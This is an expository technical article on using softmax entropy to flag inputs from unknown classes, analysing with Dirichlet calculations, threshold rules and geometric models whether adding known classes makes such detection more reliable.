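# Softmax entropy as a detector of unknown classes, and how the number of known classes affects it

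## How softmax entropy is used to flag unknown classes

Softmax entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its output probabilities over the classes it knows. Engineers use it to detect inputs from unknown classes, which were absent from training but may appear in use. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into cats, dogs, horses and sheep has no correct label for a fox. If its probabilities for a fox photograph are close together, the entropy is high, and a program can set the photograph aside instead of accepting a label. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection or open-set recognition. One argument is that entropy becomes more reliable as the number of known classes grows, because an unknown input is then less likely to favour one class by chance.

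### From logits to probabilities

The number of known classes, K, fixes the length of an ordinary classifier's output. For each input the last layer of the network produces K raw scores, called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all K known classes. The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to one. This leaves no probability for "none of these", so the most probable class is always a known one, whatever the input. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on identifying types of radio signal, rejects softmax because the normalisation assumes that the trained classes cover every case, which is false when a signal is of some other type.

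Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so four logits of 10 and four logits of −10 both give 0.25 for each class. An input that matches every known class well and an input that matches none can therefore produce the same output. (Some rival scores, such as the maximum logit, keep that level.)

### Entropy, normalised entropy and maximum probability

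The softmax entropy of an output is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It approaches 0 as one class's probability approaches 1, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has probability 1/K. Dividing by log K gives the normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1 for any K. The usual alternative to entropy is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the K outputs. A low value suggests that the input may belong to an unknown class.

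Two outputs of a four-class classifier show the difference in scale. The maximum entropy here is log 4, or 1.386 nats.

| | Confident output | Spread output |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4.57, 0, 0, 0 | 1.39, 1.10, 0.69, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.168 nats | 1.280 nats |
| Normalised entropy | 0.12 | 0.92 |

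In the confident output, the large probability contributes 0.030 nats to the entropy, and each of the three small ones contributes 0.046. In the spread output, the four terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230 nats.

With two known classes, entropy and maximum softmax probability always rank inputs identically, since one probability determines the other. From three classes on they can disagree. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.24 nats. In practice the gap between the two scores can be small even with a long output. Uehara, Tejero-De-Pablos and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Question Generation for Class Acquisition of Unknown Objects*, compared them on networks with 1,000 known classes and 50,850 images from 339 unknown ones. On CaffeNet, the oldest of their three networks, entropy reached an F measure of 0.526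 and maximum probability 0.522. (The F measure is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both unknown images accepted as known and known images classified wrongly.)

Lian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Known-class Aware Self-ensemble for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, expect an unknown input to produce relatively high entropy because it belongs to none of the known classes. Observations often agree. In *When LLMs meet open-world graph learning* (2025), which classifies the nodes of a graph, most known nodes had entropies below 0.2, while unknown nodes had visibly smoother outputs. But ordinary training only rewards the network for correct labels on known inputs. As *COMET* (2024) points out, it never teaches the classifier what to do in the regions between the known classes, so it doesn't guarantee high entropy there. Some researchers explicitly train networks to produce high entropy on unknown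 inputs.

### Turning the score into a detector

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors of unknown classes, gives the general rule: flag an input if its score is at least λ, a threshold that depends on the case. With entropy as the score and λ = 0.7, the detector flags the spread output in the table (1.280) but not the confident one (0.168). Raising λ produces fewer false alarms on known inputs but lets more unknown ones through.

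Because of this trade-off, researchers mostly report two figures that don't depend on the choice of λ. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unknown input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both among the usual metrics for images, and *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) uses them for medical imaging.

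Either figure depends heavily on which unknown inputs the tester picks. Unknowns are called near if their classes closely resemble known ones, and far otherwise. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near unknowns, and digits, textures and scenery as far ones. *Imbalanced Open Set Domain Adaptation via Moving-threshold Estimation and Gradual Alignment* (2023) similarly separates "hard" from "easy" unknown classes and attributes higher entropy to the easy ones. With the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to define near unknowns by meaning alone, so they grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" therefore means something different in the benchmark's tests with ten known classes than in its tests with 1,000.

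### Why thresholds do not carry over between class counts

The maximum entropy is 2.30 nats for ten classes and 4.61 for 100. In a ten-class classifier, an output must be spread over most of the classes to exceed a threshold of 2.0 nats. In a 100-class classifier, the same threshold flags an output divided evenly among eight similar known classes, which has an entropy of 2.08 nats even with zero probability on the other 92. A threshold of 2.5 nats may be sensible for 100 classes, but it could never flag anything with ten.

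Normalising entropy gives it the same range for any number of classes, but a threshold chosen for one number of classes may not work for another. Suppose an output puts 0.8 on one class and divides the remaining 0.2 evenly among the rest. Going from ten classes to 100 raises its entropy from 0.94 to 1.42 nats but lowers its normalised entropy from 0.41 to 0.31.

Dividing entropy by log K has no effect on detection within one classifier. Every score is divided by the same positive constant, so the inputs keep their order, and AUROC and FPR95 don't change. Normalisation only matters when comparing classifiers with different K or fixing a cut-off in advance. The choice of divisor also matters. In a formula for weighting training examples, Lian and colleagues divide entropy by K itself, so the largest possible value falls from 0.23 at ten classes to 0.05 at 100.

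### How practitioners choose the threshold

One common rule sets the threshold at a fixed fraction of the maximum entropy. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2020) used it in *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* for domain adaptation, in which a classifier has labelled images from one source and must handle unlabelled images from another, possibly including new classes. Tuning a threshold for each case would have required validation data, so they set it to log(K)/2, reasoning that the threshold should depend on the maximum, log K. They report that this value works well empirically. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation with Visual-Language Foundation Models* (2023) reuses the rule and gives the same reason.

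Half of log K is the entropy of an even split over √K classes, such as two classes out of four, ten out of 100, or about 32 out of 1,000. There is no mathematical reason for the border between known and unknown to fall there. Saito and colleagues also helped the rule by training the network to push entropies away from the threshold on both sides, except for inputs within 0.5 nats of it, which they treated as too ambiguous. With only two known classes, entropy ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats, so every input would be exempt and this part of the training would have no effect.

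Other rules set the threshold from the data. Mandal, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Generalized Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, classified actions in videos with 8, 26 or 51 known classes, depending on the dataset, and set the threshold to the average entropy of the known-class training examples. This cut-off is strict, because a fair share of known examples normally have above-average entropy. (Their detector, too, was trained to raise entropy on artificial examples of unknown classes.) *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) describes a more lenient threshold that accepts, say, 95% of the known data, and another that is set using a random collection of unknown inputs, if one is available. Unlike a fixed number of nats, a cut-off based on the classifier's own known inputs adjusts to K automatically.

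A good threshold depends on the data as well as on the number of known classes. In *Detecting Novelties with Empty Classes* (2023), a threshold of 0.1 caught most unknown inputs for a network trained on handwritten digits, whose known inputs had very low entropy. For clothing images, the threshold had to be 0.75 to avoid too many false alarms, because the network's outputs were uncertain among t-shirts, pullovers and shirts, which were all known classes. Jang, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Domain Adversarial Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation*, use no threshold. They rescale the entropies of a whole unlabelled dataset to run from 0 to 1, fit two overlapping bell-like curves (Beta distributions) to them, and compute the probability that each input belongs to the low-entropy group. This did better than every entropy threshold they tried, but fitting the curves requires a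 whole collection of inputs.

### The 2016 baseline

Most later work uses Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, as a baseline. They took unmodified classifiers for images, text and speech and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. They also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from the uniform distribution, which measures how uneven the output is. In its standard form this equals log K minus the entropy, so for a given classifier it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. The results from the divergence correlated highly with those from the maximum probability.

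The probabilities themselves were poor guides to confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Known digits still tended to score higher, and the AUROC for that test was 90%. Detection can therefore succeed even when a classifier is confident about unknown inputs, as long as it is usually more confident about known ones.

### The claim in two parts

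The claim that entropy improves with more known classes joins two statements:

1. As K grows, unknown inputs get higher softmax entropy.
2. As K grows, known and unknown inputs become easier to separate by their entropy, so that AUROC rises and FPR95 falls.

Adding known classes can raise the entropy of unknown inputs without making them easier to detect. The rise is partly arithmetic, since the maximum possible entropy increases with the number of known classes, K, and entropy in nats can go up while normalised entropy goes down. A user of the detector cares about how well entropy separates unknown inputs from known ones, which may not improve because the entropy of known inputs can rise as well. Suppose that with few classes two known inputs have entropies of 0.1 and 0.3, and two unknown inputs have 0.6 and 0.9. Every unknown input scores above every known one, so AUROC is 100%. With more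 classes, the known inputs move to 0.5 and 1.4 and the unknown ones to 1.1 and 1.6. Both unknown inputs now have higher entropy than before, but the one at 1.1 scores below the known input at 1.4. One of the four pairs is therefore in the wrong order, and AUROC drops to 75%.

A classifier's predictions on known inputs are more uncertain when the classes are hard to tell apart. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) discusses a case in which entropy was worse at separating known from unknown inputs because low confidence was justified for much of the training data. Adding finer distinctions to the label set, such as breeds of dog, could have the same effect.

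Hendrycks and Gimpel, using maximum probability as the score, found that AUROC fell with more known classes in one comparison and rose in another. For photographs of scenes given to image classifiers as unknown inputs, the average top probability was 72% with ten known classes and 56% with 100, but AUROC fell from 95% to 91%. For news stories on withheld subjects, the average top probability was 72% with six known subjects and 47% with 40, and AUROC rose from 92% to 95%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of known classes, because the 100-class images were much harder to classify (21% error against 5%) and the two news tests withheld different numbers of subjects.

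## The calculation in favour: random outputs are rarely confident when there are many classes

Unlike the comparisons by Hendrycks and Gimpel, a calculation can isolate the effect of K, but it requires an assumption about the outputs for unknown inputs. One assumption that favours the argument is that these outputs are random, with every possible set of K probabilities equally likely.

The figures below are calculations, not measurements of any network. They describe unknown inputs only, so they can't show by themselves that detection improves.

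### A random output as a broken stick

Statisticians call this assumption the flat Dirichlet distribution. One way to draw an output from it is to break a stick of length one at K − 1 random points. The lengths of the K pieces are the K probabilities. With four classes, breaks at 0.15, 0.40 and 0.92 give the output (0.15, 0.25, 0.52, 0.08).

Ecologists use the broken stick to model how species share territory or food. *On financial applications of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet distribution* (2015) uses it to show that random division produces unequal shares. When a stick is broken at random into five pieces, the longest averages 46% of the stick and the shortest 4%. With K pieces, one for each class, the longest averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)/K of the stick, which is 0.75 for two classes, 0.29 for ten and 0.05 for 100. A random output therefore always gives one class the largest share,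 but that share is small when there are many classes.

### The chance of accidental confidence

Suppose a detector accepts an input as known when some class has a probability above 0.9. How often would a random output pass?

The first piece of the stick is longer than x only if all K − 1 break points land on the remaining stretch, which has length 1 − x. Each point does so with probability 1 − x, so the chance is (1 − x)^(K−1). The pieces are interchangeable, so the same holds for any of them. Two pieces can't both be longer than half the stick, so for x of at least 0.5 the K separate chances simply add up:

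P(some class exceeds x) = K(1 − x)^(K−1)

At x = 0.9, the chance that some class in a random output exceeds the threshold is 20% for two classes, 3% for three, 0.4% for four and one in a hundred million for ten. Each added class divides the chance by almost ten. Random outputs exceed a lower threshold more often. With a threshold of 0.5, some class exceeds it in half of all random outputs with four classes and in 2% with ten.

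When x is below 0.5, more than one piece can exceed it, so the simple sum counts some outputs more than once. *Contamination of transient gravitational waves in LISA data by gaps and glitches* (2025), a paper on a planned gravitational-wave detector in space, provides the correction. Its appendix proves that r chosen pieces all exceed x with probability (1 − rx)^(K−1), or zero if rx is more than 1. For three classes and x = 0.4, the simple sum is 3 × 0.6² = 1.08, which is too large to be a probability. Subtracting the probabilities for the three pairs, 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, gives the correct answer, 0.96.

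### The mean entropy

Entropy is the average of −log p over the classes, with each class weighted by its probability p. On the stick, we drop one more random point and take −log of the length of the piece it hits. Averaging this value over all positions of the point and all random outputs gives the mean entropy.

There are now K random points on the stick, counting the extra one. The extra point splits the piece it hits into two neighbouring parts. The total length of two neighbouring parts has the same distribution whichever pair we choose, so we can use the first two parts to find the distribution of the piece's length. Their total length is the position of the second point from the left.

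For a random position u between 0 and 1, −log u behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts one unit of time on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment, however old it is. The leftmost of the K points corresponds to the bulb that lasts longest, and the second point to the bulb that fails just before it. The mean entropy is therefore the average time until only one of K bulbs still burns. With K bulbs burning, the average wait for a failure is 1/K. The next wait averages 1/(K − 1), and so on until two bulbs remain and the wait averages 1/2. Adding the waits gives

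mean entropy = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

*Large Alphabet Source Coding using Independent Component Analysis* (2016), a paper on data compression, gives the same result as ψ(K + 1) − ψ(2), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. ψ(K + 1) grows roughly like log K.

| Known classes | Chance that some class exceeds 0.9 | Mean entropy (nats) | Maximum entropy (nats) | Mean as share of maximum | Standard deviation (nats) |
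|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 72% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.83 | 1.10 | 76% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 1.28 | 1.61 | 80% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1.93 | 2.30 | 84% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1 in 10⁹⁷ | 4.19 | 4.61 | 91% | 0.05 |

Under this assumption, normalised entropy also rises, from 72% of the maximum to 91%. The shortfall from the maximum grows from 0.19 nats at two classes to 0.37 at ten, but it never exceeds 0.42 nats (0.61 bits). Because the maximum, log K, keeps growing, the shortfall becomes a smaller fraction of it.

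### Why the spread shrinks

The table's last column matters for detection because a high mean would be little use if many unknown inputs fell far below it. To see why the spread shrinks, it helps to build the random output in another way. *On the probability of forming polygons from a broken stick* (2021) recalls a standard fact: the pieces of the stick have the same distribution as K independent bulb lifetimes, Y₁ to Y_K, each divided by their total W. Putting Yᵢ/W into the entropy formula gives

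H = log W − (Σᵢ Yᵢ log Yᵢ)/W

Both sums have K independent terms. One unusual value can change the result a lot when there are two terms, but with 100, high and low values largely cancel, so W stays close to K and the second term stays close to 0.42. The entropy is therefore close to log K − 0.42, and its typical deviation from the mean shrinks roughly as 1/√K. Going from 100 classes to 10,000 would cut the deviation to about a tenth.

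The effect is clear at the threshold that Saito and colleagues use, half of the maximum entropy. With two classes, 22% of random outputs fall below it and would be accepted as known. With ten classes, the threshold is five standard deviations below the mean entropy, and with 100 classes it is 35 below. If unknown inputs produced flat random outputs, this threshold would detect almost all of them with only ten classes.

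### Unknown inputs that favour a few classes

A flat distribution makes a strong assumption about entropy, even though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. The symmetric Dirichlet distribution has one parameter, a, that adjusts this assumption. The probability density of each output is proportional to the product of pᵢ^(a−1) over all classes. At a = 1 the distribution is flat. Larger values favour even outputs, and values well below 1 favour outputs that put most of the probability on a few classes.

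The parameter a also determines the spread of the logits if these outputs are produced by drawing K independent logits and applying softmax. The logits need a standard deviation of 1.28 for a flat distribution (a = 1) and about 10 for a = 0.1. With the larger spread, the gaps between logits are usually big enough for one class to dominate.

Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, give the mean entropy for any a:

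mean entropy = ψ(Ka + 1) − ψ(a + 1)

As before, the chance of accidental confidence is the sum of K single-class chances. The next table compares three assumptions. The last sets a to 1/K, so that Ka stays at 1 as classes are added.

| Assumption | Quantity | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (flat) | Mean entropy (nats) | 0.50 | 1.93 | 4.19 |
| | Share of maximum | 72% | 84% | 91% |
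| | Some class exceeds 0.9 | 20% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10⁹⁷ |
| a = 0.1 | Mean entropy (nats) | 0.13 | 0.85 | 2.78 |
| | Share of maximum | 19% | 37% | 60% |
| | Some class exceeds 0.9 | 81% | 14% | 2 in 10 billion |
| a = 1/K | Mean entropy (nats) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| | Share of maximum | 56% | 37% | 21% |
| | Some class exceeds 0.9 | 41% | 14% | 11% |

With *a* fixed at 0.1, adding classes still makes confident outputs rarer, but much more slowly. At ten classes, one unknown input in seven gets a probability above 0.9 for some class, against one in a hundred million under the flat assumption. The spread of the entropy also follows a different pattern, growing from 0.22 nats at two classes to 0.38 at ten, then falling back to 0.22 by 100. *Inference of entropies of discrete random variables with unknown cardinalities* confirms that the 1/√*K* rule holds for almost any fixed *a*,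 but for small *a* it applies only once *K* is large.

Nemenman and colleagues, who were studying how to estimate the entropy of a distribution from few samples, found that once a is chosen, the entropy is nearly fixed before any data arrive. With 1,000 outcomes, the mean entropy is 11% of the maximum for a = 0.0007, 52% for a = 0.02 and 94% for a = 1. In each case, individual draws vary little around the mean relative to the full range from 0 to log K. This was a severe problem for estimating entropy, and it is also a serious objection to the flat calculation here, because assuming a = 1 for a large K already assumes that unknown inputs get high entropy.

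### Extra classes that only divide old ones

When Ka stays at 1, the mean entropy never exceeds 1 nat, so its share of the maximum falls towards zero as K grows. The spread of the entropy doesn't vanish, but approaches 0.42 nats. The chance that some class exceeds 0.9 levels off at about 10.5%, so roughly one unknown input in ten would get a confident prediction even with a million classes. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) considers outputs with infinitely many possible outcomes. The mean entropy there grows roughly with the logarithm of a parameter that plays the role of Ka, and having infinitely many outcomes doesn't raise it by itself.

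What would such a classifier look like? Dirichlet distributions have a convenient property: if classes are merged into groups, the parameters in each group add up. Take a classifier of ten animal species with a = 0.1, and divide each species into ten breeds. If a drops to 0.01 for the 100 breeds, adding up the breeds of each species gives back exactly the old distribution over species. A fox photograph is as likely as before to look firmly like a dog, and it now usually looks firmly like one breed of dog. The total entropy is the entropy over species plus the average entropy over breeds within a species:

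0.85 + 0.14 = 0.98 nats (before rounding, 0.847 + 0.137)

The maximum has gone up by 2.30 nats, but the mean has risen by only 0.14.

If a stays at 0.1 for all 100 breeds, merging the breeds gives a = 1 for each of the ten species, and the mean entropy over species alone rises from 0.85 to 1.93 nats. Dividing dogs into breeds would therefore have to make the network much less certain that the fox is a dog of any breed, and finer labels don't guarantee that.

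Extra outputs can also raise entropy without carrying any information. Suppose the ten breeds of each species always have identical logits. Each species' probability then splits evenly among ten outputs, which adds log 10, or about 2.30 nats, to the entropy of every input, known or unknown. The ranking of inputs by entropy stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

More classes therefore help only if the new logits for an unknown input aren't already determined by the old ones, and the gaps between logits don't grow so much that one class still gets most of the probability. The case Ka = 1 is an extreme example of such growth, since independent logits would need a standard deviation of about 100 at 100 classes. But a real network can lose much of the benefit that the flat calculation predicts even with smaller gaps.

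### Shared features in real networks

The logits of an ordinary classifier are not independent. As Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it out, the logit of class j is

zⱼ = wⱼ · f + bⱼ

Here f is a list of features that the network computes from the input, and wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and offset learned for class j. All K classes use the same f. If the last layer has 50 features, those 50 numbers determine all the logits, whether there are 60 classes or 1,000.

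One feature can therefore rule out many classes at once. Suppose a network has 100 classes, covering vehicles, furniture, plants and a few animals. When the input is a fox, a feature that responds to fur lowers the logits of nearly all the non-furry classes together. If only two furry animals remain likely, the network behaves much like a classifier with K = 2, and the other 98 outputs do little to prevent a confident prediction. When K = 2, even a split drawn uniformly at random puts one class above 0.9 a fifth of the time.

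The size of the features also affects confidence. If the offsets are zero, tripling every feature triples every logit. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.67 and an entropy of 0.83 nats. Tripling them to 6, 3 and 0 raises the largest probability to 0.95 and lowers the entropy to 0.21 nats. An unknown input that activates the features strongly can therefore produce a confident output without closely resembling any class, and adding classes doesn't change this unless their logits stay close to the largest one.

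Training tends to have the same effect. Macêdo and colleagues note that the usual loss approaches zero only as the correct class's probability approaches one, so the network learns to produce low entropy on known inputs. In their plots for ordinary networks, almost all known inputs had low entropy, and usually the unknown ones did too. This fits a small value of *a* better than a flat distribution, although the plots don't give an estimate of *a*. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, retrained their networks to produce nearly even outputs on unfamiliar objects instead of relying on such outputs to arise by chance.

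Another difficulty is feature collapse, which *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) lists among the weaknesses of softmax networks. The network maps an unknown input to nearly the same features as a known one, typically because the details that distinguish them were not useful in training. If the fox and the dog have the same f, they have the same logits and the same entropy, so no score computed from the output can separate them, for any K. The review also reports an experiment in which entropy took arbitrary values on unknown inputs and failed to distinguish them from known ones. This result does not support the flat distribution, which for large K would have kept the entropies in a narrow band near the maximum.

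The arrangement of the boundaries between classes can also help the detector. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* found that softmax confidence is unreliable on data with few dimensions, because the network extrapolates confidently to unknown inputs far from the training data. In deeper networks with more complex tasks, unknown inputs more often land in uncertain regions. A small network trained on only three classes of handwritten digit still reliably gave low confidence to pictures of clothing. The paper attributes such successes partly to how the class boundaries are arranged, which can leave a large uncertain region for unknown inputs.

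## Theoretical reasons why more classes can weaken the signal

The calculation with random outputs left out known inputs, whose entropy also depends on K.

### The lead a known class needs

Suppose the logit of the correct class is m above every other logit, and the other K − 1 logits are equal. The probability of the correct class is then

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−m))

If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by a margin m, and the softmax is scaled so that the correct class contributes 1 to the denominator, each other class adds exp(−m). At a margin of 5, one other class adds only 0.007, but 999 add 6.7. With K classes, the correct class needs a margin of log(9(K − 1)) to reach a probability of 0.9.

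| Known classes | Margin needed for 0.9 | Probability at margin 5 | Entropy at margin 5 (nats) | Normalised entropy at margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.13 | 6.40 | 0.93 |

A confident prediction still requires a wider range of logits as the number of classes K grows when the other classes have unequal probabilities. *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that if one of K softmax probabilities is at least 0.9, the gap between the highest and lowest logits is at least log(9(K − 1)). The other K − 1 probabilities sum to at most 0.1, so at least one of them is 0.1/(K − 1) or less. The highest probability is therefore at least 9(K − 1) times the lowest, and the log of that ratio is the difference between their logits.

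A fixed threshold can reject known inputs that the classifier has labelled correctly. Saito and colleagues set the threshold at half the maximum entropy, which is 2.30 nats for 100 classes. In the table, a correctly labelled input with a margin of 5 has an entropy of 2.51 nats, so the detector would flag it as unknown.

AUROC is less easily affected. When the other classes have equal logits, a larger positive margin always means lower entropy, for any K. If K grew and every input kept its margin, all entropies would rise but the inputs would stay in the same order, so AUROC wouldn't change. Training also tends to raise the margins. With 1,000 classes and a margin of 5, the usual loss, −log p, is still about 2, and a larger margin would reduce it considerably. The margin needs to be only 4.7 larger with 1,000 classes than with ten to give the same confidence.

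*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* arrives at the same formula from a simplified picture of a trained network, in which the margin is

m = s × (c + 1/(K − 1))

Here s is the strength of the features, and c, between −1 and 1, measures how well their pattern matches the closest class. For a perfect match with a strength of 5, the margin is 10 for two classes, 5.6 for ten and 5.0 for 1,000. Extra classes therefore reduce a known input's margin and also raise the margin needed for low entropy. Unknown inputs usually have weaker features or a less familiar pattern, and this difference can still separate them from known inputs when K is large.

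### Softmax must spread out if the logits are bounded

What happens if the logits can't keep growing? Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a lemma about this case. Let all n logits lie within a range of width δ. Then every softmax probability satisfies

exp(−δ)/n ≤ p ≤ exp(δ)/n

The upper bound holds because the numerator of a softmax probability is at most the exponential of the highest allowed logit, and the denominator is at least n times the exponential of the lowest. Swapping highest and lowest gives the lower bound. If δ stays fixed while n grows, every probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

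They proved it with attention in mind. Attention is the part of a language model that uses softmax to decide how much weight to give each item in its input, so n there counts input items, not classes. In one experiment, they trained a small attention model to find the largest of up to 16 items. At those sizes, its attention weights were sharply concentrated on the right item, but they spread out on larger sets. They also measured δ in two of Google's Gemma language models, on an input of about 4,000 tokens, and found averages of 5.7 and 5.8. With δ = 5.7, no item among 1,000 can receive more than 30% of the weight. However, the largest δ they found was 32.7, which is too large for the bound to rule out anything at any realistic n.

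The lemma implies that a classifier gives every input, known or unknown, an entropy within δ of the maximum, log K, so all normalised entropies approach 1. Unknown inputs can still have higher entropy than known ones, so the lemma doesn't imply a lower AUROC, but a detector must rely on differences that are small compared with the full range.

The lemma applies to classifiers only with some care. An attention layer processes longer inputs with weights it has already learned, whereas engineers who add classes normally retrain the output layer, and the new logits can have a wider range. Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why logit ranges stay small in practice. The first is that wrong labels in the training data discourage very large weights, which should hold for classifiers too. The second is that the training signal fades once the output is sharp, but with more classes this happens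 only at a larger margin. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) analyses a multiplier on the logits that grows with the number of items. If the multiplier grows much more slowly than a critical rate, the probabilities become equal, and if it grows much faster, the entropy falls to zero. The effect of adding classes therefore depends on how fast the logits grow with the number of classes.

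### A geometric model of known and unknown inputs

The models with equal rivals and bounded logits leave out the random variation that can put inputs in the wrong order. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) analyses a model that includes it. The features of each known class form a round cloud of points, following a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres of the clouds all lie at the same distance α from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other. Unknown inputs form an identical cloud centred on the origin.

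Their score measures how densely the known classes fill the space around an input. It adds up one contribution from each class, which is larger the closer the input is to that class's centre. Let D be the average score of known inputs minus the average score of unknown ones. Morteza and Li proved that D falls as K grows. With the averages worked out, their result becomes

D ∝ 1 − exp(−α²/4) − (K − 1)(exp(−α²/4) − exp(−α²/2))

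A known input lies close to the centre of its own class, and the other K − 1 centres are about √2 α from that centre. An unknown input lies at distance α from all K centres. Each added class therefore raises the average score of unknown inputs more than that of known inputs. For α = 3, D is proportional to 0.80 for two classes and 0.05 for ten, and it is negative for 11 or more.

They also simulated the model with α = 10, 512 features and between ten and 100 classes, and the share of unknown inputs accepted as known rose with K. The fall in D can't explain this rise, because at α = 10 each added class changes D by only about one part in 70 billion. A better explanation is that random variation moves an unknown input towards some centres and away from others, and with more centres the nearest one tends to be closer.

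This is a result about density, not about entropy, because the density score depends on the overall level that softmax discards.

### Entropy in the same geometry

The model can also illustrate the effect on entropy. The ideal classifier for these clouds computes each class's logit as the dot product of the input's features and the class centre. Because the centres are at right angles to each other, the K logits for an unknown input are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of α.

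Since −log pᵢ equals the log of Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus zᵢ, the entropy is that log-sum minus the average logit, weighted by probability. For very large K, random variation in the sums evens out. The mean of exp(z) is exp(α²/2), so the log-sum is about log K + α²/2. The weighted average logit is about α², because softmax favours high logits. Subtracting gives

entropy of an unknown input ≈ log K − α²/2

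This agrees with the argument for more classes, which is that the entropy of unknown inputs rises with log K while the gap between that entropy and its maximum stays fixed.

Physicists call the sum of exponentials the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida solved. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) applies the model to attention and notes that the simple average is valid only above a freezing point, below which a few of the largest terms dominate the sum. Here that point is K = exp(α²/2), or about 7 classes for α = 2, 90 for α = 3 and 3,000 for α = 4. The entropy formula holds only when K is far above this point. For α = 3 and a million classes, it gives 9.3 nats out of a maximum of 13.8.

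For a known input, only one logit follows a different distribution. The correct class's logit is higher by α² on average, or 9 units for α = 3. With ten classes, this usually suffices, because the best of the nine rivals averages about 4.5. As K grows, however, the rivals' combined weight keeps growing while the correct class's lead stays the same. For large K the typical probability of the correct class is roughly

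p ≈ 1 / (1 + K exp(−α²/2))

As K grows far above exp(α²/2), the softmax probability of the correct class falls towards zero. For α = 3, it is about 1% at 10,000 classes. The entropy of a known input then approaches log K − α²/2, which is also the value for an unknown input.

As the number of known classes K grows, the entropies of known and unknown inputs both rise, but they become harder to tell apart. The entropy shift caused by one unusual logit shrinks roughly as 1/K, while the random variation between inputs shrinks only as 1/√K. The variation eventually becomes much larger than the shift, and AUROC falls towards 50%.

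Entropy is only part of the cause. In this model the best possible score is the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all classes, because it is proportional to the ratio of the known inputs' density to the unknown inputs' density. With α = 3 and a million classes, even this score has an AUROC of at most 55%. At smaller K it has an advantage over entropy, because it keeps the overall level of the logits. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 100-class image classifier. An easy image and a misclassified one had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998, but the logs of their sums were 32.5 and 14.1.

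The whole calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any network, and its most important assumption is that α stays fixed. With α = 3 and 1,000 classes, the best of the rivals would average 9.7, above the correct class's 9, and the classifier would get most known inputs wrong. To be right about 95% of the time, it would need α to be about 5. The freezing point would then be about 270,000 classes, so most known inputs would still get confident predictions at 1,000. The model predicts trouble mainly when added classes make the classifier itself much less accurate. (With two classes it has a different problem, since two independent logits often differ by several units by chance.)

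### Fitting many classes into few features

The geometric model also needs at least as many features as classes, because a d-dimensional space can have at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. In real networks, the number of classes K often exceeds the number of features d. With 512 features, 1,000 logits can vary in at most 512 independent ways, so most of the combinations that independent draws would produce are impossible.

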